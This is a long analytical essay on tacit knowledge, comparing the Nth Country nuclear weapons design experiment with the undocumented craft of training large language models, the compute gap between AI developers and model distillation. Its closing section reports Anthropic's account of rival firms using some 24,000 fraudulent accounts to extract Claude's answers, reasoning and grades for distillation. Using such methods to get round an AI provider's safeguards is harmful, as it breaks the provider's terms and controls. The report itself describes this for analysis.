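In 1964 Livermore began an experiment that at first seems to contradict the thesis. American officials worried about how many more countries might acquire nuclear weapons, and called the next unknown one the "Nth country". Livermore asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a weapon using only unclassified publications. A third, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified government documents, has collected the surviving papers.

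The laboratory tried hard to prevent the three from picking up anything informally. All questions and answers had to be in writing, because a raised eyebrow could give away a secret (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969, *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*). Other Livermore staff carried out calculations and experiments on request, but were not to volunteer anything. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the laboratory's reports on the project, compared them to a New Englander who tells a tourist that yes, this road goes to Boston, without mentioning that the tourist is driving the wrong way.

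The physicists finished a design in December 1966 after about three person-years of work, nearly half of it spent writing up the design. In April 1967 the laboratory gave them the results of a hypothetical test. Dobson later recalled Frank telling them that the weapon would have produced an explosion on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

The historian Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, doubts that the experiment shows much. Government censors removed nearly all the technical parts of the 1967 report, and in the remaining fragments Livermore's own reviewers are sceptical. Their calculations, which used codes that the three physicists did not have, disagreed with some of the physicists' figures, and they thought confidence in the predicted yield was unwarranted. Wellerstein concludes that outsiders cannot tell whether the design would have worked,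 and guesses that it would have produced a few kilotons at most.

The government has since released the 1969 report with most of its pages blacked out. In it, Frank states outright that the experiment was successful and that this fact was not secret, so Livermore evidently believed that the three had done what it asked of them. The surviving passages don't explain what counted as success, so the technical question is still open.

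The three did only part of what a weapons programme does, however, because the ground rules left out producing fissile material, engineering and fabrication. They also had Livermore's staff to run their calculations and experiments. The staff offered no advice, but a new laboratory in an Nth country could not have counted on such competent work. The three were also unusually able. When someone asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, and placed these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

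Frank did not think the experiment showed that design was a matter of paperwork. He mocked the post-war belief in an atomic secret that would fit on "a few pieces of paper", and said most technical people thought understanding was much harder to transfer. The physicists' few surviving comments are rather reminiscent of Los Alamos in 1942. Selden found it incredible that they kept underestimating how long the work would take. The physicists also said that a major part of the problem was working out the right questions to ask, which had also held up Collins's laser builders.

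The experiment weakens one part of the case for tacit knowledge. If Livermore's verdict is right, people with no apprenticeship could produce a credible basic design from a library in less time than a new recruit took to become useful. This is consistent with MacKenzie and Spinardi's position, because they had already allowed that simple weapons are more forgiving than advanced ones. But their argument about designers' judgement then applies mainly to advanced weapons, and for a first weapon they have to rely on the difficulty of manufacture, which the experiment didn't test. A design on paper also can't supply the confidence that American and Soviet designers got from many hundreds of tests, which Wellerstein thinks is the hardest thing for a newcomer to acquire.

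### Uninvention

MacKenzie and Spinardi use "uninvention" to mean that after a long enough break, perhaps two generations, nobody alive would have the skills to build nuclear weapons, and the remaining drawings and old warheads would not be enough to work from. People would still know that the weapons are possible, and a country could build them again, but it would have to repeat much of the original work. MacKenzie and Spinardi add that secure control of fissile material would still be essential, and that they can't rule out a simpler route to a crude weapon.

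They thought this might also happen by accident to countries that kept their weapons but stopped testing them. The United States had already experienced this briefly. During a three-year voluntary moratorium on tests that began in 1958, designers came to trust their codes more. One recalled that people started to believe their calculations, and that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". When testing resumed, one explosion showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated how ageing affected some of their weapons.

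American nuclear testing stopped again in the early 1990s and has not resumed since. In 1993 Los Alamos brought together 22 of its leading current and former staff to discuss the future. Several feared that plenty of people would be willing to certify an untested weapon, especially one they had designed themselves. One suggested that if tests were impossible, the country should consider giving up its ability to design weapons altogether. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, the record of the meeting contains no objection to this suggestion.

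The laboratories tried to replace testing with simulation and smaller experiments. Their staff went back to test data from the 1950s and 1960s stored in filing cabinets, and rewrote old two-dimensional codes in three dimensions for new supercomputers. Some experienced people still worked there. Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* (2005) described a working weapons designer at Los Alamos and called him something of a rarity. In the same decade, the laboratories said they intended to certify weapons without nuclear tests. People made a good deal of knowledge explicit because they could see that they were about to lose it.

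It is hard to tell how well this has worked. When weapons were still tested, a designer who was wrong could find out within a fraction of a second, and MacKenzie and Spinardi report that the wiser designers valued this. Without tests, a laboratory that has lost essential skills without noticing might be as confident as one that has kept them. The laboratories have continued for decades without full tests, but their survival doesn't show that their judgement is as good as it was.

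The uninvention argument may also put too much weight on individual designers. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves describe the knowledge behind a weapon as spread across physicists, computing specialists, engineers and factory workers, none of whom could produce it alone. This knowledge depends partly on the specialists' ability to work together. As testing stops and large-scale simulation grows, they may find new ways of working together, and the knowledge would then change rather than simply vanish when the designers retire.

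MacKenzie and Spinardi describe nuclear weapons design as a skill that fades unless designers keep using it in nuclear tests and pass it on. But an organisation might survive changes in its members and methods if its specialists can still understand one another's work. If the know-how depends this much on cooperation, a rival that hired one excellent designer, or a laboratory that kept only a few, would have much less of it than either might think.

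## What training teams know that their papers leave out

Lewis Tunstall writes in a lecture abstract, *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, that most of the decisions that matter in training a strong language model never reach the published paper. He works at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and builds some of its own, and his team has tried to write those decisions down. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, on 11 trillion tokens, using 384 Nvidia chips for nearly a month.

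SmolLM3 is far smaller than a frontier model, and frontier developers are rarely so frank. OpenAI came closest in April 2025, when it published a recorded conversation between its chief executive, Sam Altman, and three of the people who built GPT-4.5. Several technical reports from 2026 also describe training runs that went wrong. Meta had set a precedent in 2022 by releasing the day-to-day logs of its OPT-175B model, but few developers followed. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, says that complete logbooks appear only "on rare occasions". These accounts all come from insiders, and outsiders can check few of them, but they are still the best evidence that frontier training depends on know-how that stays with teams and their machines.

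### Choosing the data

The SmolLM3 team had to divide a fixed number of training tokens among English web pages, other languages, computer code and mathematics. For English, it had two large public collections, one better for school subjects and the other for common sense. It trained the model on 100 billion tokens at each of five ratios of the two and chose an even split. For code, it started with a published recommendation that code make up a quarter of the data. This made the model significantly worse on English tests, so the team cut code to a tenth. Mathematics got 3%, because the available collections were so small that a larger share would have meant repeating them more than five times.

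These published percentages may not help much with a different model. The recommended quarter presumably suited the models it was tested on, but it didn't suit SmolLM3. Common sense is a poor guide too. Hugging Face warns that scientific papers, which look like ideal training material, often don't help and can make small models worse. In earlier projects, the company had tried two published methods for setting the proportions automatically. Both tended to increase the share of whatever data was most plentiful, and neither beat careful trials by hand.

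The order of the data also matters, because the material a model sees last strongly influences its behaviour. Teams therefore save their best data for the end, and sometimes change their plans during the run. When Hugging Face's previous model, SmolLM2, fell behind in mathematics and code, the team built new datasets and added them partway through. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's engineers made similar changes, adding more mathematics and non-English text and cutting back material they had come to think was poor. The final recipe shows which data a team used and when, but not how to respond when a new model has a different weakness.

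### Trusting small experiments

Hugging Face could test its data on a full-size model because its final model was small. Frontier developers have to extrapolate from much smaller models, as the first section described, and some effects don't appear until late in training. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the company Poolside, describes preliminary experiments in which one way of adjusting the weights seemed to work until about 450 billion tokens into training, when parts of the model began to fail, layer by layer. A trial on 100 billion tokens, the length Hugging Face used, would have ended well before the failures began.

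OpenAI's team spent about a year preparing to train GPT-4.5. It made several very large trial runs and looked for improvements whose benefits lasted as the model grew. Even so, one team member said that how different parts of the work scaled was among the more surprising things they found, according to the notes in Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*.

Extrapolating from small models to large ones seems to be easier in post-training. Nathan Lambert, who worked on post-training at the research institute Ai2, describes the Tülu 3 project in Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*. His team ran about 80% of its experiments on a model with 8 billion weights and only a handful on the largest, with 405 billion. He writes that results now transfer extremely well across model sizes, though less well from one base model to another. Even so, the team evaluated about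 a thousand saved models during the project.

Even careful small tests can miss problems in a full training run. Within hours of SmolLM3's launch, the training speed collapsed for two reasons. The full dataset overfilled a shared storage system, which the smaller test datasets had not done. The program that fed data to the chips also built an index that grew with the planned number of training steps, so short tests had hardly shown the problem. SmolLM2 had used an older program without this flaw, but nobody had realised that this mattered until the team replaced it. The team copied the old program across. The error curve then became noisier because the old program read long documents straight through, so the engineers had to shuffle the data before relaunching.

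Training then ran smoothly for two days. At about 1 trillion tokens, the team compared SmolLM3 with saved versions of SmolLM2 from the same point. SmolLM3 was doing worse, although it was nearly twice the size and had better data. The model was too big for one chip's memory, so the software split each layer between two chips and filled each part with random starting weights. But it gave both chips the same random seed, the number a computer uses to generate random values, so the two parts started out correlated instead of independent and the model learned less efficiently.

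The team found the fault within a day of noticing the gap, by training a smaller model with and without the split. They could do this quickly because they had already tested nearly everything else that differed from SmolLM2. The repair took a couple of lines of code, and the team started the run again. A newcomer with no earlier model for comparison would have seen the error falling and the test scores rising, and might well have continued the run to the end.

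Hugging Face's final recipe doesn't show how much compute went into experiments and debugging. Dobson's *What training a world-class LLM looks like* cites the playbook's figure of more than 160,000 chip-hours, over half as much as the final run used.

### Reading a run that looks wrong

Engineers watch the error, which they call the loss, throughout a training run. It should fall gradually, but sometimes it jumps and recovers, and sometimes it keeps climbing until the model is useless. The engineers have to judge which kind of jump they are seeing. When Altman asked the GPT-4.5 team how often a run looked really bad and then turned out to be fine, the answer was "probably about half the time", according to extracts collected in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. A team member compared the work to reading tea leaves. Lockwood notes that Meta's engineers recorded watching curves in a similar way in the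 OPT-175B logs.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's weapons designers also had to decide when to believe a noisy signal, but in OpenAI's best-known example the engineers' intuition failed. The GPT-4.5 run kept crashing at a low rate, perhaps once in a hundred or a thousand steps, and showed several apparently unrelated symptoms. The engineers voted on the likely cause, and the real one got the fewest votes. It was a bug in a simple summing function in PyTorch, a widely used open-source library, on a code path that most users never reach. Fixing it cured all the symptoms. The team's refusal to ignore a rare crash helped, as did the tools it had built for telling hardware faults from software faults.

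Many recent models are harder to keep stable because they are mixtures of experts. In these models, a router sends each token to only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. This saves computation, but experts that receive too few tokens stop learning. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes two occasions when the loss climbed out of control. The engineers traced the first to rounding errors in the sums that correct the model's last layer. They labelled the second "Undetermined" after finding unused experts and abnormally large signals in the early layers, but no clear cause. The signals had begun to spike about 7.5 trillion tokens into training, long before the second failure. The engineers tried returning to a saved state from around 15 trillion tokens and winding down training early from there.

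In 2024, before the rounding fault, the Llama 3 report described using more exact arithmetic for sums of this kind. Poolside's engineers later had to fix a similar problem near the last layer of Laguna M.1. All three teams could have read the same literature, but a published warning only helps a team that recognises that it applies to their own work. Such lessons seem to spread more easily within one company. Poolside applied what it had learned from M.1 to its next model, XS.2, from the start and had no further stability problems.

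Teams can also use a remedy without fully understanding it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reports notable instability in training and two remedies that its engineers found by experiment. One limits certain values inside the model. The other updates the router separately from the rest of the network. Whenever the loss jumps, the software automatically rolls training back a little and switches on this second remedy. A reader can copy both, but anyone who changes the design will have to test whether they still work.

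Other oddities turn out to be harmless once explained. In the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), engineers at the software company JetBrains saw sixteen regular dips in the loss during each phase of training. Each phase used sixteen blocks of data, and the sorting method had put duplicated documents at roughly the same place in every block. The loss dipped there because the duplicates were easier to predict. The team checked that this did no measurable damage and left it alone. An engineer who had never seen the pattern might have spent days investigating it.

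### Recovering from hardware failure

Training chips work in step, so one failure can stop thousands of them. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips. Of these, 47 were planned, for jobs such as maintenance, and 419 were unexpected. That gives

54 × 24 ÷ 419 ≈ 3.1 hours

between unexpected interruptions. The individual chips were quite reliable, since this works out at one interruption for every five or six years that a single chip runs. A large cluster fails often because it has so many parts.

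Suppose that failures grow in proportion to the number of chips, with everything else the same. On 100,000 chips, the time between interruptions would be

3.1 × 16,000 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 0.5 hours,

or about thirty minutes. Meta later published figures for a cluster of this size, and they are worse. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, give one failure every eighteen minutes, though they call this an estimate in one place and production data in another.

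Assuming proportional growth may therefore be too optimistic. Salpekar and colleagues also report 2.3 interruptions per thousand servers per day on a cluster of about 32,000 chips. With the usual eight chips per server, scaling that rate proportionally to 100,000 chips would predict a failure every fifty minutes. Part of the difference may come from the age of the equipment. OpenAI's engineers said that failure rates are significantly higher early in a new hardware generation's life and drop later, as people come to understand it.

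The cost of all this depends on how quickly the team can restart. If failures come every m minutes and each recovery takes r minutes, the share of time left for training is roughly

1 − r/m,

ignoring any work lost since the last saved state. With Llama 3's three hours between failures, a ten-minute recovery would use up only about 5% of the time. With eighteen minutes between failures, it would leave 44%. Ten minutes was the best that Meta managed by conventional methods at this scale, after a lot of engineering. Its new system restarts only the group of chips that contains the fault while the others carry on. This cut the stall to three minutes and raised the useful share to 80%. Two companies could buy identical clusters and run identical model code, and the one with the old recovery procedure would get little more than half as much training done.

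To shorten restarts, Meta's engineers had to examine each part of the delay. Finding replacement machines could take five minutes, so they kept spares ready. Opening the connections between chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips but about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step after a restart could take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal one. Someone who had worked only on small clusters would not have seen any of this.

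Much of this know-how is already in software, though. Only three of the Llama 3 interruptions needed significant manual work. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) describes software used on the American supercomputer Aurora that swaps in a spare machine after a crash. The software also detects machines that keep running but produce meaningless numbers, which would otherwise spoil the saved model. The Salamandra team, by contrast, had to resubmit the job by hand after every failure, although it pointed out that ordinary scheduling software could do this. By August 2026, Foreman was teaching automatic restarts in a course for Argonne National Laboratory (*Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, 2026).

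People still have to deal with faults that produce no error message. On its cluster of 32,000 chips, Meta traced 37 interruptions involving corrupted numbers to seven machines, and finding the cause took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion had suddenly become enormous. The engineers worked out which machine held those weights and found the fault there. They then wrote a tool to look for such faults automatically by repeating the same training on many machines and comparing the results.

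OpenAI has moved in the same direction. Amin Tootoonchian, its chief system architect, said in the GPT-4.5 conversation that his team could barely keep up with the company's old system. He wanted the network to handle its own faults without troubling the people training the model. In a later episode of the OpenAI Podcast, *Why AI needs a new kind of supercomputer network*, an OpenAI engineer said that the company's new network design lets individual users stop worrying about their jobs failing. The host added that OpenAI was releasing the design openly.

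### Practice tasks and scoring

Reinforcement learning also needs programs to run the model's tools and score its attempts. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) lists what stopped its runs. Some causes were ordinary, such as memory faults or losing the network connection to the scoring program. Others came from the learning process. After a restart, short attempts finished before long ones, so the scheduling software underestimated how long attempts would be and ran out of memory. The engineers refined the estimates, which then went wrong again because one of the programs that run the tasks produced attempts less than half as long as the others did on the same coding problems.

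Some training problems are harder to notice than a crash. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, compares three ways to keep the router in a mixture-of-experts model from collapsing during reinforcement learning. All three prevent the collapse, but they leave the inside of the model in different states, and the comparison argues that these states put different limits on how capable the model can become. A team that checked only for collapse might pick the worst of the three without knowing it. To see the difference, the team would have to measure the model's internal state during training, which takes about 9% more computation.

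Hugging Face found one of its errors by talking to the model. Its data-processing code had deleted every system message, the standing instructions for how a model should behave, and the error hadn't shown up in the test scores. The tests were partly improvised, and one of the main ones, for long documents, wasn't ready until a few days before the release. Frontier developers have a harder version of this problem because they aim at hundreds of tests at once, and Lambert says good practice for doing so is "far from established".

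### Deciding what to abandon

If a team waited to fix every fault, it would never start training. OpenAI's engineers said that they almost always begin a run with many unresolved issues and have to judge which ones justify a delay. At one point during the GPT-4.5 run, the predicted finish was two years away. Another team might have given up at that point, but the estimate came down as the engineers removed faults while training continued.

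Hugging Face says it restarted SmolLM3's training because half of the weights had started badly, so the finished model would probably have been no better than SmolLM2 while costing nearly twice as much to train. The team had done only about an eleventh of the planned training and was certain of the cause. Nvidia's engineers were in a worse position because they had already trained on about 15 trillion tokens and didn't know what had gone wrong. They wound the run down early to save what they had.

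Lambert advises managers to expect failed runs and not to overreact. He says that managing "yolo runs", in which a team gambles on a large run without testing every change first, is a coveted skill that the people closest to the models keep to themselves. He thinks organisations fail when senior staff insist on technical choices that the experiments don't support, or force someone's contribution into the final model to keep them happy. These judgements concern colleagues as much as models, and they are hard to put in a technical report.

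### DeepSeek and Huawei's chips

DeepSeek's experience suggests that much of a team's training know-how is specific to the machines it uses. By 2025 the company had a very strong record of training models on Nvidia chips. Chinese regulators then encouraged it to use Huawei's Ascend chips for its next model, R2, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek couldn't complete one successful training run on the Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia for training and kept the Ascend chips for running finished models.

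The failed run on Ascend chips looks like Glasgow's first year with the sapphire, when visits from an expert didn't produce a result straight away. But the sapphire method had already worked in Moscow, and it isn't clear that anyone had trained a comparable model on Ascend chips before. The chips may also have been worse. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported complaints about their stability, slow connections and software quality. We therefore can't tell whether the run failed because of missing know-how or inferior equipment.

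DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, and reports disagreed about how it had trained the model. Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend chips. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, citing Reuters, reported that Huawei said its chips did part of the training of Flash, the smaller version, and that DeepSeek had not said whether it also used Nvidia chips. Quartz (2026) also treated the split between Huawei and Nvidia chips as unknown. According to eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026), DeepSeek's own report claimed that it had verified one technique for dividing the work on both makes of chip. These reports do not establish that DeepSeek had moved its main training to Huawei chips.

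Better evidence came in July from a Shenzhen research group that included Huawei. The group post-trained all 1.6 trillion weights of V4-Pro on Ascend 910C chips, which had been Huawei's best at the time of the reported R2 failure. In *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, Tom's Hardware was sceptical because the first announcement gave no measure of efficiency, and pointed out that post-training is much less demanding than pre-training.

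The group's technical report, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), reports that with the openly available recipe, the chips used only 11.67% of their theoretical computing power for the model's own calculations. The group raised this to 34.22%. As a rough comparison, Meta reported 38–43% for Llama 3, a simpler kind of model, on Nvidia chips. The engineers had found that communication between chips took up about half of the working time, and that DeepSeek's method for handling long texts left the chips' calculating units mostly idle while data moved. They changed how they divided the work and rewrote the slowest routines, partly with the help of an AI agent.

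The group nearly tripled the useful work from the same chips by changing only the software and how they used it. That gain is a fair measure of how much the working recipe depends on the machine, at least for this model. It also shows that a team with access to the chipmaker could work out much of the missing recipe in about a year, but not that anyone can pre-train a frontier model on these chips.

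Moving to a new generation of chips from the same maker can cause similar trouble. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of training on 504 chips, cites Solar Open, a model trained on newly released Nvidia B200s, which some standard software didn't yet support. When the team expanded from 16 machines to 60, its measured training speed fell from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens a second, and it had to retune the system to recover.

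### How much of this is tacit

Collins's kinds of tacit knowledge fit these examples fairly well. The table sorts them by kind and marks what has happened to each since.

| Know-how | Collins's kind | Present state |
|---|---|---|
| How leading developers organise their training teams (Interconnects) | Concealed | Only secret |
| Which sums need more exact arithmetic (Llama 3, Nemotron, Laguna) | Mismatched salience | Written down and built into software |
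| That a short test can hide a fault in the full run (Hugging Face) | Mismatched salience | Written down |
| Whether an odd-looking run is healthy (OpenAI) | Ostensive | Mostly unwritten |
| When to start with known faults, and when to give up (OpenAI, Hugging Face) | Ostensive | Mostly unwritten, apart from rules of thumb |
| That an older program for feeding data avoided a slowdown (Hugging Face) | Unrecognised | Built into software, and now written down |
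| Why DeepSeek-V4's remedies keep training stable | Unrecognised, if anyone knows it at all | The remedies are in software, the reasons are unclear |
| How to replace a failed machine and resume (Meta, Aurora) | Ostensive, when people did it by hand | Built into software |

Collins's fifth kind, knowledge that people may never be able to describe, doesn't clearly appear anywhere. The nearest candidate is the judgement involved in reading a curve, but a computer has already stored the curve as numbers, so it is easier to study than the feel of grease on a thread. Nvidia's second failure doesn't belong in any row because nobody knew the cause, so a competitor could have hired the whole team and still not have got the answer.

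The rows also change over time. Several began as something an engineer did by hand, then became a script, and later a standard feature. The knowledge that stays unwritten tends to be about whatever the team is doing for the first time.

### Whether insiders overrate their craft

Engineers have reasons to describe their work as difficult. Their pay depends partly on being hard to replace, and a mysterious bug makes a better story than a month in which nothing happened. Meta's Llama 3 engineers saw few jumps in the loss and never had to intervene to stop a run from diverging. Even SmolLM3's final run was mostly uneventful once it got going.

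The same insiders also give estimates that make tacit knowledge look like a small barrier to copying. Hugging Face thinks that two or three people with enough computing power could probably pre-train a model like Llama 3 today. Lambert thinks that two to four focused engineers could apply the Tülu methods, and estimates that pushing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. According to Deciphr AI's notes, GPT-4.5 took "hundreds of people", almost all of OpenAI's effort. But when Altman asked how small a team could now retrain GPT-4, Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of GPT-4.5's pre-training, said five to ten people.

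Nobody has tested these estimates, and they concern older models. Paino was describing people inside OpenAI, who would have its current software, its clusters and everything the company had learned since GPT-4. Ten outsiders with the GPT-4 paper would be in a very different position. Oppenheimer's original estimate for Los Alamos was similarly low, but he was guessing about something nobody had built, while Paino's company had already done the job he was describing.

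The small numbers weaken the argument that the know-how is spread too widely through an organisation for a small group to carry. If a handful of people can repeat last year's work, much of the know-how for it must be in the software they use, and the rest could leave with a few employees. Know-how about older models evidently loses its value quickly.

Evidence that doesn't depend on people's opinions of their own skill is more convincing. Hugging Face's debugging costs, Meta's recovery times and the Ascend efficiency figures are measurements, and Nvidia's engineers gained nothing by admitting that they couldn't explain a failure. These examples show that missing know-how wastes a good deal of computing power. They are much weaker evidence of how long a competent outsider would take to acquire that know-how, since nearly all the accounts come from teams that already had experience. Even Lambert,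 who gives a lot of advice about managing people, writes that computing power is "still the largest determining factor of success".

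## The view that secrets are short and computing power is the barrier

Others share Lambert's view that computing power matters more than know-how. Two claims usually support this view, and people tend to treat them as one. The first is that the most valuable secrets of AI engineering are short and so leak easily. The second is that leaders have so much more computing power than followers that a follower who learned every secret would still be behind. Either claim could be true without the other. A short secret might still take years to find, and a follower might be short of both chips and know-how.

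### A few lines of code

The best-known version of the claim that secrets are short comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations event *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he asked for more government help against industrial espionage. He said that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", and that people were surely trying to steal them and might be succeeding.

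Amodei didn't explain the figure, but so little code could be worth so much by making training more efficient. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion, and a small change would give the same result with 10% less computing power. The change would save $100 million. For a rival whose run costs $100 million, it would save only $10 million. A stolen secret of this kind is therefore worth most to a thief who already has a lot of chips.

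The length of a secret doesn't show how hard it was to find, or what else a thief needs to know. Hugging Face fixed SmolLM3's faulty starting weights with a couple of lines of code, but it noticed the fault only because it had an earlier model to compare against. Anyone who stole the corrected program would benefit from the fix without knowing what those lines were for, and could easily lose that benefit when adapting the program to other machines. The short lead on Collins's laser was also a compact secret. Amodei was also asking for protection that would help his own company. He may well be right that some of the most valuable secrets are tiny, but those secrets could still be a small part of the know-how.

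### The tenfold gap

Amodei made the claim about computing power in the same conversation. He said that the cost of a given level of capability falls roughly fourfold a year, but that companies respond by spending more, because a bigger budget still buys a better model at any given time. He thought DeepSeek's costs were about in line with this decline. He concluded that the United States should keep restricting China's access to advanced chips.

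Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) makes a fuller case. Epoch AI is a research institute that collects data on AI development. By its figures, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI asks whether companies in their position can make up for a tenfold disadvantage by using their chips more efficiently.

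Suppose a developer's results depend on A × C, where C is its computing power and A is how efficiently it uses it. The leader's advantage is then

(A of leader ÷ A of follower) × (C of leader ÷ C of follower).

If the follower learns everything the leader knows, the first fraction becomes 1 and the second is still 10. To catch up, the follower would have to be ten times as efficient as the leader, which would require knowing a great deal that the leader doesn't. An improvement that both sides can use doesn't change the gap.

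Epoch AI therefore looks for improvements that help followers more than leaders. It doubts that followers invent things faster, because testing an idea properly takes a lot of computing power and some inventions save more of it in larger runs. Scaling laws, reasoning models and the modern kind of language model all came from Google or OpenAI, although DeepSeek has produced notable methods of its own and scarcity may push followers to take risks. Copying doesn't favour followers much either, because leaders can read followers' papers and download their models. Distillation does favour followers, and Epoch AI tentatively guesses that it shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it.

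Epoch AI's data include a case that is hard to explain by computing power alone. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, scored about 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Its training took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released about six months earlier, scored about 147 with some 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. Grok 4 therefore used about 86 times as much computing power for roughly the same score. At Amodei's rate of efficiency gains, fourfold a year, the six months between the releases explain a factor of about two, which leaves a factor of about forty unexplained.

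The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and Epoch AI thinks the model was probably inefficient for its size. Moonshot may also have had help from other companies' models. But these caveats probably don't explain the whole fortyfold difference, which suggests that a company can waste most of a very large budget.

### Copying from papers and announcements

Nobody Collins interviewed had built a TEA laser from written sources alone. AI developers have had more success, but it took time. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 without releasing the weights. EleutherAI, a volunteer group, formed to reproduce it and by early 2022 had built a model with 20 billion weights, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Two years after the paper, Meta released OPT-175B, which it called comparable to GPT-3. Several other companies had announced models of similar size by then. A shortage of chips can explain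 EleutherAI's result but not Meta's timing, although Meta may have started late.

AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a cleaner test because the copiers knew its general design but not the detailed architecture, the training objective or the tricks that made training work. A small academic team still came close within seven months, and published its system, RoseTTAFold, on the same day in July 2021 that DeepMind published its full paper. Reading from a chart, Epoch AI puts RoseTTAFold at 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 at 90.2% on a measure of how well a predicted shape matches the real one. Epoch AI also estimates that the academics used about half as much computing power as DeepMind.

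The remaining ten points could be due to missing know-how, less computing power or both. The academics came from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which had worked on predicting protein structures since the 1990s. They could copy DeepMind's work without visiting because they already had most of the skills a visit might have taught them.

Reasoning models, which are language models trained largely by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, spread even faster. OpenAI announced the first, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 the following January. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and o1 about 4 × 10²⁵, but it calls the o1 figure a guess because it had to make assumptions about which model OpenAI started from. If that guess is right, DeepSeek came close to o1 on some tests with about a tenth of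 the computing power.

Epoch AI also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after o1's announcement. Nobody has confirmed this. OpenAI had probably finished o1 before announcing it, so all these intervals understate OpenAI's lead. They are still short enough to rule out the idea that each new method stays within the company that found it. Knowing that the task was possible must have helped, as it did with nuclear weapons.

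These successes resemble the Australian group's measurement of sapphire more than the failed attempts to build the laser. In each case an experienced team had an outline, good equipment and a clear way to tell how well it was doing. The successes are therefore weak evidence about what a team without that experience could do with the same outline.

### How distillation works

A follower can also learn from a finished model by using it. The follower writes or collects many questions and tasks that call for the ability it wants, such as writing code. It sends them to the stronger model, the teacher, and keeps the answers, along with the reasoning if the teacher shows it. Where it can check the answers, for instance by running the code, it discards the wrong ones. Then it trains its own model, the student, to predict the remaining text token by token, as in pre-training but with the teacher's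 answers in place of web pages. The student has usually been pre-trained already, so it doesn't have to learn language from scratch.

Distillation originally meant training a student model on the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives "big" 60% and "large" 35%, the student learns that both are acceptable, whereas a written answer contains only one of them. A company distilling its own model has all these probabilities, but someone paying to use a rival's model usually gets only the text, so the student learns less from each answer.

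DeepSeek distilled R1 into several small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family using 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens. Hugging Face pre-trained SmolLM3 on more than two thousand times as many tokens. Epoch AI gives the results below. AIME is an American school mathematics competition, MATH is a collection of mostly easier competition problems, and GPQA consists of difficult science questions with four possible answers each.

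| Model | Weights used for each token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept 86% of R1's score on MATH. On GPQA, where guessing would give 25%, it scored 33.8% and R1 scored 71.5%. Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score several-fold for GPQA and by a factor of hundreds or more for MATH. Distillation seems to work well for methods the teacher can demonstrate in its answers, but not for broad factual knowledge, at least with a small model. OpenAI's own "mini" models also tend to be worse at recalling facts.

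Epoch AI thinks distillation probably gives a several-fold saving across a wide range of abilities, but its evidence is limited. Olmo 3, a model from the research institute Ai2, beat the best open models of similar size on several tests while using a sixth of the tokens. Distillation was only one part of Ai2's method, so it contributed at most a sixfold saving.

### Anthropic's accusations

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in violation of its terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, mainly for coding and tool use, and over 3.4 million to Moonshot, for a wider range of tasks that included operating a computer and interpreting images.

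DeepSeek accounted for about 150,000. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade work against a scoring guide. A follower can use these grades in reinforcement learning, so it gets both examples to imitate and judgements of which attempts are good from the teacher model.

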